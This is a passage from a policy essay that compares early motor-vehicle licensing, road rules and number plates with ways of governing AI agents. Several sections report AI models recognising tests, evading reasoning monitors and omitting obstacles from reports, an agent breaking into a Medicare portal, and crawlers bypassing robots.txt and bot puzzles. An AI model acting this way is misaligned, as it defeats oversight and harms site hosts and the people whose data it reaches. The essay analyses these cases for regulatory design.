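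Driver training has done no better in trials. Around 1980, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned about 16,000 high-school students to an intensive driving course, a shorter one or none. The trained students had slightly fewer crashes in their first months of driving but no lasting advantage. Training also encouraged some of them to get licences sooner, which put them at risk earlier. A test may still make people practise who otherwise would not, but nobody has measured this for the 1930s.

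The evidence is strongest for taking licences away. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina (2007) studied drink-driving laws in 46 American states and found that fatal crashes involving alcohol fell by about 5% where police or licensing officials could suspend a licence at once. Suspension after a conviction had no clear effect, which suggests that prompt suspension matters a good deal.

From the start, British courts could suspend the licence introduced in 1903 if they convicted the driver of anything worse than a first or second speeding offence. They could also have the conviction written on the licence, so that the next magistrate saw the driver's record. In 1930 Parliament made a year's disqualification the normal penalty for driving while drunk. The power to take drivers off the road was the most useful part of the system for bystanders, and it did not depend on a driving test.

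Pinski (2022), in *Right or Privilege?*, a history of Californian licences, argues that the threat of suspension became more effective as a licence became more essential to daily life. But suspension doesn't physically stop anyone from driving. A study of fatal crashes in California in the 1990s estimated that, per mile driven, suspended drivers were almost four times as likely as licensed drivers to cause one. The estimate shows that many people ignored their suspensions, but it doesn't measure the effect of suspension, because many of them were bad drivers beforehand.

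### What would a licence for an agent cover?

A driving licence attaches to the driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1930, running a bus in Britain required a licence for the vehicle, with a certificate that it was fit for use, as well as licences for the driver, the conductor and the route. With an AI agent, lawmakers could likewise license the model, a particular version of it, the operator or the task.

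The model is the most obvious candidate for a licence because it makes the decisions a driver would make. But a Briton who passed the driving test in 1935 could rely on that pass into old age, while models change every few weeks. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, on 3 September, followed by an update on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, a card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A licence for "the model" would either lapse with each change or cover software that nobody had examined.

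A licence for each version would solve this but require constant testing, and an examiner would have to decide what counts as a version. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, covers several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their results differed, so a licence for one could not have covered the others. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full public safeguards had refused throughout.

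The agents in the two incidents of 2026 ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so a licence for those products would not have covered them. Licensing would have to cover the whole system, including its filters, tools and internet access, much as a bus company needed a certificate for the vehicle as well as a licence for the driver.

The operator is the best target for suspension, because operators are people or companies with something to lose. A licence could require them to keep records, monitor their agents and be able to stop them. OpenAI would have risked losing such a licence after July. But a travel agency that rents an agent to book hotels could hardly pass a technical examination, and a licence that required only a fee and an address would repeat the 1903 system. Most states that allow driverless cars already license the company, since there is no human driver to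 test.

Licensing by task would suit plainly dangerous work, such as testing attacks on software. It would not have protected Services Australia, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, a task no legislature would think to license.

Whatever the licence covers, thousands of copies will share any flaw that the examiner misses. An incompetent motorist who passes a driving test endangers the people on one route at a time, whereas about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages during OpenAI's test. But an examiner who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them, and a developer that hosts the model can correct every copy at once, which is impossible with drivers.

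### Candidates that recognise the test

Learners drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, but the driving test still works because it measures skill, and a learner who can't reverse round a corner can't fake it. Agents' skill is rarely in doubt, and those that broke into Hugging Face were very capable. The examiner needs to know how an agent will behave when nobody is examining it, and good behaviour in the test is evidence of that only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards.

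In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the open road, and from 2017 the European Union required road measurements as well as laboratory ones for new car models. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

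Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It had already appeared in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, the model wrote those words during one test and added that it would prefer honesty about what was happening. OpenAI uses a wider term, metagaming, for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front of it. OpenAI's researchers note that metagaming does no harm in itself, but that a model would need it to get around monitoring. They also warn that it may stop appearing in the model's written reasoning, where people can see it.

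OpenAI reported in its November system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Yet the two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the equal scores as a sign that alignment got worse, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. He also considers it safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course.

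That last step is a forecast. OpenAI found other faults despite the signs of awareness, such as a greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of reports, and those signs do not prove that a model would have behaved worse if it had been unaware. But it is hard to see how an examiner could rule that out from test results alone. In September OpenAI added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

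Tests therefore show danger more reliably than safety. If a model breaks into a practice system, it is able to break into systems, even if it knew it was being tested. If it declines, it may be well behaved, incapable, or aware of the test. A licensing authority could reasonably refuse a model on a bad result, but should not treat a good result as proof of safety. It would still need to watch the model in ordinary use, as the police watched drivers who had passed, and to have the power to suspend it.

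### Pre-release review in the United States

American companies let the government test their models before 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to a Commerce Department centre for security tests, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which the president signed in June, asked for voluntary access to models up to 30 days before release and stated that it created no licensing requirement.

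Practice soon looked different, first with Anthropic's withdrawn models and then with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company had told the government who was in the "small group of trusted partners" allowed early access. Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI also objected to making such a government process the long-term default. The same day, the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic to supply its Mythos 5 model to a small set of approved organisations.

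The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it or whether it stops companies sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to countries like Australia, whose public agencies are among the bystanders.

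Critics on both sides of American politics call the result licensing, including the liberal Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in a June essay, *What Should Be Done* (2026). The result is close to the reverse of the British licence of 1903, which councils had to issue on payment and only a court could suspend.

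### For and against licensing agents

The best argument for licensing starts with the bystander. Someone whose records sit on a hospital server cannot inspect the agents that may attack it, and might never learn of an attack. A lawsuit comes too late and needs a known defendant. Developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, and they keep much of that knowledge secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith in place of verifiable evidence. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, a regulator could examine them far more thoroughly than anyone ever examined millions of motorists. SecureBio took less than three weeks to find a weakness, see a corrected version and deliver a final report.

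Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to register them with the government and disclose their size, training data, test results and known risks. Developers would not have to meet any standard or pass any test, which would avoid most of the trouble with tests. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a registration would quickly halt the model's use. Software might even check the registration each time a customer used the model. In effect this is the driving licence of 1903, which was easy to get but could be lost, with buyers doing much of the enforcement. Suspension is the part of driver licensing with the best evidence behind it, so it is a sensible part to copy first.

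The main objection to licensing is the power it gives officials, who can ask for almost anything if a company can earn nothing from a model until they approve it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that conditions which at first serve the public could turn into controls on speech, and points to the Chinese government's veto over AI products. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. County clerks who sold driving licences lacked this leverage because they could not choose whom to license.

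Licensing can also favour the companies it is supposed to restrain. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers have read the unpublished American framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Stratfor's analysts expect restrictions on American models to slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. If they are right, bystanders might face more agents from developers outside the licensing system. A pass might also create false confidence. A driving licence has never excused careless driving, but a developer that had met the official standard would surely say so in court.

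Some of these objections apply much more to secret and discretionary licensing than to licensing in general. Published criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court would answer part of the complaint about power, and the American constitution may require them anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, count as speech, but he wants free-speech protections in any system that licenses them. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required the censor to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. An official who fears an imminent cyberattack would find that slow, but the government kept Anthropic's two models off the market for nineteen days in June, long enough to hold a hearing.

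## Rules of the road and the new duties of pedestrians

Licensing determines who may drive, while the rules of the road set which side drivers keep to and who gives way to whom. These rules also bind people who have never owned a car. Some need almost no policing, but those that protect pedestrians need a good deal, because drivers gain by breaking them.

### Two kinds of rule

When two cars meet on a narrow road, it makes no difference whether both keep left or both keep right, as long as they do the same. A driver who picks the wrong side crashes head-on. But a driver who stops for a pedestrian loses a few seconds, while one who drives on usually loses nothing, because most pedestrians will jump back. The table shows both situations with invented numbers, where higher numbers mean better results.

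| What the driver does | Result for the driver | Result for the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the agreed side, as the oncoming driver does | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the other side | −10 | −10 |
| Gives way to a pedestrian | 0 | 1 |
| Drives on, and the pedestrian jumps back | 1 | −1 |

Game theorists call choosing which side of the road to drive on a coordination problem. Once everyone expects everyone else to keep right, a driver does worse by switching, so the rule is self-enforcing. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right overnight, and drivers complied for their own safety.

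A driver who ignores a pedestrian gains a point. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed one point to outweigh that gain. If a fine takes away 20 points and the police catch one offender in thirty, the expected loss is about 0.7 points, so the driver still gains by driving on. The pedestrian could refuse to jump out of the way, but would risk death, while the driver would risk a dented wing and a day in court. Many drivers give way anyway, out of decency or fear of hurting someone. The table leaves out conscience, which the rule depends on where there is no constable.

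The distinction is slightly less clear on real roads. A driver who expects to meet nobody may drift across the middle or cut a corner, and a peer told the House of Lords in 1931 that few things caused more accidents. At a crossroads, both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each also wants to go first.

### From Eno's leaflet to the Highway Code

William Phelps Eno, a rich New Yorker who reportedly never drove a car, began campaigning for traffic rules in 1900 because carriages kept jamming the city's streets. In 1903 the New York police adopted his "Rules for Driving" and handed them out as a leaflet. Drivers had to keep right, overtake on the left and signal before turning or stopping. These were mostly coordination rules, and nearly every driver gained by following them once others did. In 1921 Eno set up a foundation to draft traffic regulations and help the police, according to the Eno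 Center for Transportation's *Herbert Hoover (1929-1933)*.

States and cities made American traffic law, and their rules differed in many details. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, could not impose a single code, so he convened a conference that could recommend one. According to Transportation History (2021), more than 900 people attended the conference's opening in Washington on 15 December 1924, including police officers, motoring officials, manufacturers and members of civic groups.

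The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Traffic Control* (1924) already contained the main proposals. The committee complained that almost every motorist, however good a citizen, sometimes broke traffic laws because so many of the laws were unreasonable or unenforceable. It wanted drivers to keep right, stop before entering a main road and give way at other junctions to vehicles from the right. It also wanted states to forbid towns to set speed limits below 15 miles an hour. Many towns had set lower limits to protect pedestrians. The median state limit for cities had been 10 miles an hour in 1906, according to Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007).

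The committee acknowledged that motorists showed little inclination to let pedestrians cross at junctions without an officer, and that officers often cared more about keeping vehicles moving. It thought this partly explained why pedestrians ignored the rules. It still wanted cities to require pedestrians to keep to marked crossings, though it doubted how far the law could compel someone who was mainly risking his own life. It also wanted more playgrounds, "so that street play for children may be eliminated".

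Longreads (2014), summarizing an essay based on Norton's work, attributes the conference's preference for cars to the dominance of the motor industry. The committee's membership only partly supports this. Eight of its 39 members came from motoring clubs, vehicle makers, or cab and truck businesses, including the chairman, who ran the Automobile Club of Missouri. The others included railwaymen, insurers, police officers, highway engineers, and one delegate each from the National Congress of Parents and Teachers and a Chicago women's club. No member specifically represented pedestrians. Eno belonged to the committee but missed its meetings, and he endorsed the report with reservations.

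In 1926 a second conference approved the Uniform Vehicle Code, a set of model statutes that any state could enact. In business and residential districts, drivers had to yield to pedestrians at crossings without a signal or an officer. Between crossings, pedestrians had to yield to vehicles. Pedestrians already had reason to yield because a car could kill them, but drivers could save a few seconds by not yielding, so police had to enforce the drivers' duty. In practice the new duty on pedestrians mainly changed who was to blame. A person struck between crossings had now broken a rule, which helped drivers who pleaded contributory negligence, the victim's own carelessness, in court.

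Britain took a softer approach with the *Road Traffic Act 1930*, which required the transport minister to write a code of directions for everyone using the roads, get both Houses of Parliament to approve it and sell it for no more than a penny. Breaking this Highway Code was not in itself an offence, but any party to a civil or criminal case could use a breach as evidence for or against liability. If a driver cut in and hit a cyclist, a prosecutor could not charge the driver with breaking the Code, but could cite the breach as evidence of careless driving. The cyclist's lawyer could also cite it in a claim for damages.

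Courts did not always apply the 1930 Act's rule on the Highway Code. In a 1938 exchange published by UK Parliament, an MP complained that a Chatham court, reasoning that the Code was not law, had dismissed a charge against a motorist who crossed the white line and had an accident. The minister replied by restating the rule. Parliament has kept it in nearly identical words in the Road Traffic Act 1988, as quoted in Grace's Guide's *Highway Code*.

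The first edition of the Highway Code came out in April 1931. It included a reminder that everyone had a right to use the highway and an instruction that pedestrians always walk on the footpath where there was one. In the Lords debate recorded by UK Parliament (1931), Viscount Cecil objected that a very large proportion of country roads had no footpath, and that road-widening was removing the grass verges where walkers took refuge. Another peer, who sat on the committee of the Royal Automobile Club, thanked the minister for meeting the motoring organisations' points and called the result more or less an agreed code. Any party to a court case could cite the Code, so a driver could use it as evidence against a pedestrian who had strayed from the footpath.

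### How Americans on foot lost the street

In 1920 a Milwaukee schoolteacher, Bessie Buckley, asked her local newspaper whether streets were "for commercial and pleasure traffic alone". Norton cites her letter to show that the question was still unsettled. By custom, anyone could use the roadway, including pushcart sellers, children at play and people crossing wherever they liked, as long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city and not to motorists. Juries usually made the car owner pay. When police in Kansas City tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols.

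Motoring organisations feared new restrictions. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned in 1920 that bad publicity about deaths could make restrictions almost unbearable, and argued that people had to learn that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". The clubs found the word "jaywalker" useful. A jay was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was at first someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Safety campaigns narrowed the word to people who crossed away from the corner or against the signal. Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining what they had done wrong. In Syracuse a man dressed as Santa denounced them through a megaphone, and at a New York safety parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

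After the Cincinnati vote on speed governors, the industry took its case to newspapers across the country. George Graham, of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, launched a service that gave newspapers blank accident forms, drew its own conclusions from the completed ones and sent the papers its statistics. He had announced the main finding in advance: pedestrians were to blame in most cases. Graham also chaired the Hoover conference's committee on public relations. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90% of accidents on jaywalking, and he suspected a smoke screen.

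Los Angeles found a way to get pedestrians to follow the new rules. Signs against jaywalking, paid for by the local motoring club, had achieved little. In January 1925 the city adopted an ordinance drafted by Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student working for a commission that motoring interests dominated. The ordinance required pedestrians downtown to use the crossings and obey the signals. At the club's urging, the city delayed enforcement while the club ran a publicity campaign, with nightly radio talks in the final week. Police then blew whistles at offenders, mostly without arresting them, and relied on the amusement of onlookers to discourage jaywalking.

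The ordinance also required drivers to stop for pedestrians who raised a hand where there was no signal. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, nobody was hurt because "no pedestrian believed" that the cars would stop. Norton concludes that the motorist's most persuasive claim to priority was the physical threat he posed. In an interview with ITS International, he explains that the Hoover conference based its 1927–28 model ordinance for cities on the Los Angeles one, and that American jaywalking laws descend from it. California did not tell its police to stop ticketing people for crossing safely in mid-block until 2023.

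Much of the teaching targeted children. In 1925, 1,300 Detroit schoolchildren watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence the child to a week of washing blackboards. Jain argues that motoring associations, courts and safety campaigners used children's deaths to make moral demands of drivers, but even more of mothers and children. These demands were hard to meet in crowded districts, and a St Louis resident wrote in 1918 that keeping a child out of the street there was practically impossible. Shill (2021), in *The Future of Law and Transportation*, adds that clearing the streets fell hardest on poor children, immigrants and people of colour, who relied on them most.

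Playgrounds and pedestrian tunnels near schools did protect children. But the public paid for the tunnels, which Los Angeles voters agreed to finance at the motoring club's suggestion, and a club official also valued them because they "expedited vehicular movement".

### Did the campaigns empty the roadway?

Historians disagree about how much the motor industry's efforts mattered. Scott Bottles concluded from a study of Los Angeles that the public chose cars and the city changed to suit them. Clay McShane gives more weight to an alliance between motoring interests and city planners, and describes clashes between drivers and pedestrians in New York. Peter Baldwin found that people in Hartford, Connecticut, gave up the streets under pressure from traffic rules and safety measures. Norton builds on McShane and Baldwin. A review of his book, reproduced by Automobile and American Life (2009),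 praises it for showing that interest groups, not the technology, decided how people would use cars.

Some of Norton's own evidence favours Bottles. Cincinnati's voters rejected speed governors by about seven to one, and a well-funded campaign may not explain such a margin. Fear of cars also changed people's behaviour without any campaign. Norton accepts that frightened people stayed out of the roadway and taught their children to look both ways, and that many adults still crossed where they pleased after the new laws came in.

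Braun and Randell (2021) argue in *The vermin of the street* that cars came to dominate streets because the law let heavy, fast vehicles move through them, not because of speed and weight alone. The law thereby made the road a place where people tolerate violence they would not accept elsewhere. Parliament never made it a general offence to cross in mid-block, yet British pedestrians gave up the carriageway too. This rough comparison suggests that fear was the main reason pedestrians left the roadway, and that the American campaigns had more influence on who took the blame when somebody was hit than on whether people walked in the road.

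### Robots.txt

Websites have had a rule for visiting programs since 1994, when the Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed it on a mailing list. The owner puts a plain text file, robots.txt, at the top level of the site. Each entry names a program, or uses an asterisk to mean all of them, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. Crawlers, which are programs that go from page to page collecting their contents, are supposed to read this file first. A newspaper that wants to keep out GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, writes "User-agent: GPTBot" on one line and "Disallow: /" on the next, where the slash stands for the whole site.

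A crawler that ignores robots.txt still receives the forbidden page, unless the site's owner has added a separate barrier. Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* describes the file as historically an informal request.

For many years search engines had good reason to honour that request. A site that appeared in search results gained readers, and a search engine that annoyed sites risked losing access to them. But a crawler collecting text to train an AI model sends back few readers, so the site gains little by admitting it. Like a driver who does not stop for a pedestrian, an owner whose crawler ignores the request benefits at someone else's expense, getting the text while the host pays for the traffic.

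AI agents complicate the rule further, because many of them fetch pages only when a user asks a question. Such fetches grew more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), which also compares the companies' policies. OpenAI says the rules in robots.txt "may not apply" to its ChatGPT-User fetcher, because a person starts each visit. Anthropic says its bots respect the file in all cases, and xAI's documentation does not mention the question. OpenAI has a point, since nobody expects an ordinary browser to check robots.txt. But a browser shows the page and its advertisements to a person, whereas an agent passes the page to software.

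Measured compliance with robots.txt depends on who measures it and what they count. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from about 3% to 13% by the second quarter of 2025. For the last quarter of that year, Digiday gives TollBit's figure as 30%, while *Wired* reported just over 13%. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page-fetching agents that TollBit identified in Europe reached pages that sites had put off limits, according to PPC Land (2026). TollBit benefits from alarm about bots because it sells publishers a way to charge them, but even its highest figure implies that most AI requests do not bypass robots.txt.

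An independent study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), found that bots complied less as rules became stricter, from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. Search-optimisation crawlers complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, but individual bots varied widely. The payoff table would predict this, because a bot loses little by slowing down but gets no content if it stays away.

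Agents sometimes break rules because they read them poorly. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether six AI agents checked robots.txt and the site's terms of service when given scraping tasks on real kinds of website. In one set of trials, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok fetched robots.txt almost every time. Yet in almost 70% of the violations, the agent read robots.txt, saw no restriction there and disregarded terms of service that forbade scraping. After a stern legal warning, most of the agents stopped fetching either document.

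### Who pays for the crawlers

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used to serve images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from bots, which accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that costs the most to serve. Human readers mostly want popular pages, which cost less to serve because the foundation keeps copies in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the foundation has to send from its central data centres. That October it reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed partly to AI systems and search engines that answer questions directly.

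Smaller hosts were less able to absorb the cost. Read the Docs, which publishes manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it more than $5,000. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that fighting crawlers had taken 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week. The crawlers ignored robots.txt, and he could not simply block them because they spread their requests across tens of thousands of IP addresses.

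Many open-source projects responded by installing Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after an Amazon crawler overloaded her server. Before sending a page, Anubis makes the visitor's browser solve a small math puzzle. This delays a person by a second or two, but a company fetching millions of pages has to pay for the computing to solve millions of puzzles. After GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, installed Anubis, only 3% of about 81,000 requests over two and a half hours got through. But in August 2025 Codeberg, another code host, reported that AI crawlers had started solving the puzzles.

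The burden then falls on human visitors. Anubis normally needs JavaScript, so it blocks people who turn JavaScript off for privacy, and it takes longer on an old phone. Other sites use CAPTCHAs, the tests that ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights. Searles and colleagues (2023) found that people took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and were right 50% to 84% of the time, while bots took under a second and were almost always right. By 2025, according to TollBit, AI browsers that looked human in site logs were solving CAPTCHAs too. A blind reader with an unusual browser may now have more trouble getting in than the programs these tests are meant to stop.

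Sites are also restricting bots more widely. According to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), 12.7% of sites tell AI crawlers by name to stay out, and another 27.2% tell all bots to do so. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has an interest in this too. Some hosts refuse every visitor that looks automated, and *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) points out that this also blocks useful services, including accessibility tools. It proposes a file specifying in more detail what agents may do on a site, such as search or fill in a form. Like robots.txt, the file would work only if agents chose to comply. Cryptographic identification of bots addresses a different part of the problem, since it would let a site tell one company's agents from another's.

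Crawlers that collect training data still cause most of this burden. Fortune (2026) reported figures from HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, showing that these crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. But the same figures show traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms growing by 7,851% in a year, no doubt from a small base. If hosts treat these agents as they have treated crawlers, human visitors will face more tests.

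### Agents built to obey the law

Fines and requests work poorly when breaking the rules benefits offenders and they seldom get caught, so some lawyers want developers to build obedience to the law into AI agents. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *Law-Following AI*, proposing that agents refuse to break a broad set of laws, even on their principal's orders, as a decent employee would. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principal loyally without a human accomplice's fear of prison. They also argue that the law could place duties on agents without granting them rights.

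The proposal fits the Medicare breach better than a speed limit or a licence would. Breaking into a computer system is a crime in most countries, and an agent that treated that prohibition as a fixed limit would have stopped and reported that the non-public data was unavailable.

One objection is that much law is too vague for a machine to follow. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) tries to express British road rules in formal logic. Rules for manufacturers, such as brake standards, translate fairly easily. Rules for drivers, such as the duty to drive with "due care and attention", are harder because they require knowing how people behave and weighing competing interests. Modern language models can at least read such rules without anyone translating them into code, but the agents in *ScrapeBench* made mistakes on simpler questions than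 what counts as due care.

Choosing which country's law an agent should follow is also difficult. An agent run from California may visit servers in fifty countries with different rules on privacy, copyright and speech. Developers could begin by barring agents from conduct that almost every country forbids, such as fraud and breaking into computers. This would leave out most of what troubles website hosts, because ignoring robots.txt is not in itself a crime. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign when dismissing part of the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI.

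Strict obedience could also make agents tiresome. The 1924 committee found that almost every motorist occasionally broke some traffic law, and police overlook many violations that an agent might refuse to commit. An agent that lectured its user about every minor breach would lose customers to one that did not. A developer has little reason to accept that loss unless its competitors must do the same.

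A more serious worry for bystanders is that the law may already favour whoever has the more powerful machine. Law-following cars in Los Angeles in 1925 would have stopped for a raised hand, which human drivers did not, but they would also have treated anyone crossing between corners as being in the wrong. If AI companies come to dominate rule-writing for agents, as motoring interests dominated the Los Angeles commission, agents that follow the rules will enforce those companies' preferences.

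The Highway Code is a possible model for making robots.txt more than a polite request without making it a criminal offence to ignore. The European Union took a step in that direction with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that their training-data crawlers will follow robots.txt. Signing is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The promise does not cover pages that an agent fetches to answer a user's question.

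A legislature could go further and copy the British rule from 1930, so that ignoring a site's robots.txt would count as evidence in court without being an offence. A small host could then cite the violation as well as its server bill. But the British rule let any party rely on the Code. If lawmakers copied that too, an AI company could cite the absence of a robots.txt file as evidence against the host, just as a driver could point out that a pedestrian had left the footpath. To protect bystanders, lawmakers would have to let the evidence count only against the visitor.

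## Number plates, the duty to stop and agent IDs

A website owner has to find out who runs a crawler that ignores robots.txt before holding anyone responsible for it. People run down by cars had the same problem. From the 1890s, legislators dealt with it by requiring a mark on every car, a register linking each mark to an owner, and drivers to stop after an accident and identify themselves.

### From names to numbers

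The Paris police ordinance of August 1893, which introduced the driving test, also required every motor vehicle to carry a metal plate with the owner's name and address and a permit number, so anyone who could read the plate knew where the owner lived. In 1901 the French government ordered number plates nationwide for cars that could exceed 30 kilometres an hour.

New York was the first American state to register cars, also in 1901. Owners paid a dollar, gave their name and address, and displayed their initials on the back of the car in letters at least three inches high. Many people share the same initials, and in 1903 the state switched to numbers. Owners still had to make their own plates, often from leather or wood, until the state began issuing them in 1910. Massachusetts had issued plates since 1903.

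From the start of 1904, Britain's Motor Car Act 1903 required owners to register their cars with a county or county borough council for a fee of 20 shillings. The council assigned a mark of code letters and a number, which the owner had to display on the front and back of the car in characters three and a half inches high. A stranger who read "P 417" learned only that Surrey had registered the car, and had to use the council's register to find the owner. The British plate therefore gave motorists more privacy than the Paris one.

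Many motorists complained that number plates made a private car look like a cab, or its owner like a convict, and that the police would use them to harass drivers. Some accepted plates as part of a bargain, because the 1903 bill originally abolished the speed limit and relied on catching dangerous drivers instead. MPs kept the plates but put a speed limit back in.

### A hit-and-run in 1905

Suppose a car from Surrey knocks down a cyclist near St Albans in 1905, and the driver does not stop. The 1903 Act required a driver to stop after any accident to a person, horse or vehicle that happened because the car was on the road. If asked, the driver also had to give his own name and address, the owner's, and the car's number. A driver who knowingly broke these rules could be fined up to £10 for a first offence.

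A farm worker sees the collision and tries to read the plate. Someone with ordinary eyesight can read characters of that size from about 25 yards. A car doing 20 miles an hour covers that distance in about two and a half seconds, often in a cloud of dust. But the worker reads "P 417" and tells a constable.

The constable writes to the clerk of Surrey County Council, who looks up the number and sends back the owner's name and address with a description of the car. The description matters because the worker may have misread a digit. If the register describes a green two-seater but a large red tourer hit the cyclist, the constable knows something is wrong.

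The constable would then visit the owner, who might not have been driving. If the driver had committed the offence of dangerous driving and had not given his name, the Act required the owner to give any information he had that might identify the driver. An owner who refused committed an offence himself. But if the owner truthfully said that a thief had taken the car, the police could not use the number plate to trace the driver any further. In 1930 Parliament widened the owner's duty to cover other driving offences, and required drivers who had not given their details at the scene to report the accident to the police within 24 hours.

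The cyclist could sue only if he knew the driver's name, and even then he had to prove that the driver had been careless.

Tracing a car by its number plate could also fail because no witness had noted the number. In April 1905 a car killed a four-year-old boy, Willie Clifton, in the Hertfordshire village of Markyate, and the driver did not stop. The *Daily Mail* offered a £100 reward for information, which suggests that nobody had a usable number. The car belonged to Hildebrand Harmsworth, a brother of the newspaper's proprietor. Harmsworth's chauffeur, who had been driving, went to prison.

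### Why drivers fled, and what they did to their plates

A driver who has hit someone has a reason to leave. Suppose stopping will cost him 100 units in fines and damages, and that if he flees and the police find him he will pay the 100 plus a penalty for fleeing. If the police find half of those who flee, the penalty must exceed 100 for stopping to be cheaper on average. If they find one in ten, it must exceed 900. Number plates help mainly by raising the chance of being found, so that a moderate penalty can deter fleeing. A fine of £10 was small compared with the damages for a serious injury.

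American legislatures set heavier penalties. In 1910 New York made it a felony for a driver who knew he had injured someone to leave without stopping and giving his name. One driver argued that this forced him to give evidence against himself, which the state constitution forbade. In 1913 New York's highest court rejected the argument in *People v. Rosenheimer*, reasoning that the state could have kept cars off its roads and could therefore attach this condition to their use. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar California law in 1971 by five votes to four.

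Some owners also hid their numbers by letting mud or oil cover them, and homemade plates were easy to forge. Parliament anticipated both tricks in the 1903 Act, which made it an offence to forge a mark, lend one to somebody else, or drive with an obscured number unless the driver had taken all reasonable steps to keep it legible. Constables could enforce these rules by looking for unmarked or filthy plates.

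Vehicle registers never made it possible to catch every driver. In recent years, more than a century after number plates were introduced, drivers have fled the scene in roughly a quarter of American pedestrian deaths.

### Drivers from another state or country

A car can be traced by its number only if somebody knows which register to check. In October 1909, sixteen European states signed a convention in Paris that addressed this problem for foreign cars. Each country agreed to recognise the others' certificates for cars and drivers, so that motorists could cross borders without a new examination. In return, the car had to carry an oval plate next to its ordinary number, with its country's letters, such as GB or F. A witness in France could then tell the police which country to contact. The convention did not give injured people a new way to sue a driver who had gone home.

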